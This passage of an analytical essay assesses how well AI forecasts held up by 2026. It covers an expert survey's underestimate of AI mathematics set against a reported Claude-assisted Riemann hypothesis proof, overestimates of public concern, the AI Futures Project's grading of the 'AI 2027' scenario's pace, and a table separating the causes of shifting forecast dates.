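The review's October timing favours Todd's conclusion, because many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. The best score on a test can only rise, so any forecast that AI had already passed was certainly too low. But nobody could mark a forecast as too high until the year was over, because AI might still reach it. A count of misses in October will therefore contain too few overestimates, though this doesn't cast doubt on the misses Todd lists, several of which were very large.

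### The mathematics forecast

The largest known miss came from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

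The researchers had expected it to take about 29 years, and it took less than two. A month before that proof, Todd wrote in his review that AI seemed to have solved another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He also reported that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

A median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution in the first two years, if the chance is the same every year. A good forecaster can occasionally give a 4% chance to something that then happens. But the superforecasters of 2022 gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Todd gave a 7% chance to a solution to such a problem by December 2027. A series of such surprises, all in mathematics and all in the same direction, suggests that the forecasters shared a mistake about the subject.

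Todd thinks his mistake was to expect a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. A few people did not make this mistake, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In July 2025 he predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The mathematics case also shows that a record of revisions can reveal little about accuracy. The survey's HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, but in the survey that produced the most recent date, researchers were wrong about mathematics by 28 years.

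### Forecasts that ran too fast

Public concern about AI is the clearest case of forecasters expecting faster change than occurred. The AI Digest group expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2%, more than three times the actual figure. Some forecasters predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses or safety fears to alarm people. The low numbers make the result sensitive to rounding, and Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply chose 1% or 2%. *AI 2027* also overestimated public concern, and by August 2026 this was the scenario's largest error.

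Forecasts of AI's practical use don't all err in that direction. LEAP panelists mostly expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and he counts that forecast as correct. His only forecast that may prove too high is that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

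Individual forecasters could overestimate benchmark progress even when the group did not. One participant in the AI Digest survey, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. They said people usually expect the opposite mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

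Some records can't help answer this question because they count misses without giving their direction. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions. A reader would have to sort the misses to learn whether they predicted too much or too little.

### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave dated figures for many measures, so its authors can estimate how fast the real world is moving through their scenario. They express the result as a ratio. In effect,

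pace = time the scenario took to reach today's level / time it really took.

In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI's actual valuation reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario's rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. They calculated that at the slower pace it would begin after 32 months (21 / 0.65), in December 2027. They thought slower growth in computing power and staff would push this to mid-2028.

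The overall figure depends on how one averages the predictions. The mean across all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, but the seven predictions about computing power, which was mostly on pace, raise both figures. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58–66%. They chose this method because they were less uncertain about computing power than about what AI can do with it.

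Individual measures varied much more than these averages. SWE-bench Verified was far behind, rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of to the predicted 85%. The 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace of the group's originally published curve, but that curve contained an error. Compared with a correct curve for a scenario of the same speed, its pace was 104%. The measure of how much AI speeds up AI research was behind mostly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that this arguably made the grading too harsh, since the speed-up had grown considerably during the year.

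By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%. Because each estimate covers the whole period since publication, a small rise can imply a large increase in the recent pace. If progress averaged 65% of the scenario's speed over the nine months to December 2025 and 80% over the full 16 months to August, it must have averaged (16 × 0.80 − 9 × 0.65) / 7, or 99%, over the last seven months.

That calculation assumes that the group graded the same predictions both times, but in August it removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The removed benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, which had one of the worst results. If five measures had paces of 20%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 100%, their average would be 68%, and dropping the lowest would raise it to 80% without any change in AI. Removing predictions about computing power that were on pace would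 lower the average.

Removing predictions once their date has passed can be justified, because an old result is weak evidence about the current pace. But to measure the change, the group would have to recalculate the February figure without the removed predictions. Until then, the rise from 65% to 70–90% can't show how much faster AI was progressing in 2026.

### Telling the causes apart

A forecaster's date can move later for several reasons at once. The table gives the pattern each reason would produce on its own, and the evidence for it in 2025.

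| Cause | Progress on fixed measures | What happens to the forecasts | Evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slowdown | Falls below its own earlier trend on several unsaturated measures, and stays there | Forecasters with different methods move dates later and lower their near-term scores | Weak: one lull of about six months on the ECI, gone by December |
| Changed definition | Stays on trend | The date moves for the new milestone but not for the old one | Little: the AI Futures Project adopted an easier milestone, which should have made its dates earlier |
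| Changed model | Stays on trend | The date jumps when the forecaster adopts the new model, even with the same data | Strong for the AI Futures Project's December delay |
| Passing time | Stays on trend | The median slips gradually, by an amount that the old probabilities imply | Strong for Kokotajlo, whose 2024 probabilities implied about two and a half years of delay by January 2026 |
| Earlier over-optimism | Stays on or above its earlier trend, but below what the forecaster had expected | People who had expected the fastest progress move furthest | Strong for Greenblatt, who had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August |
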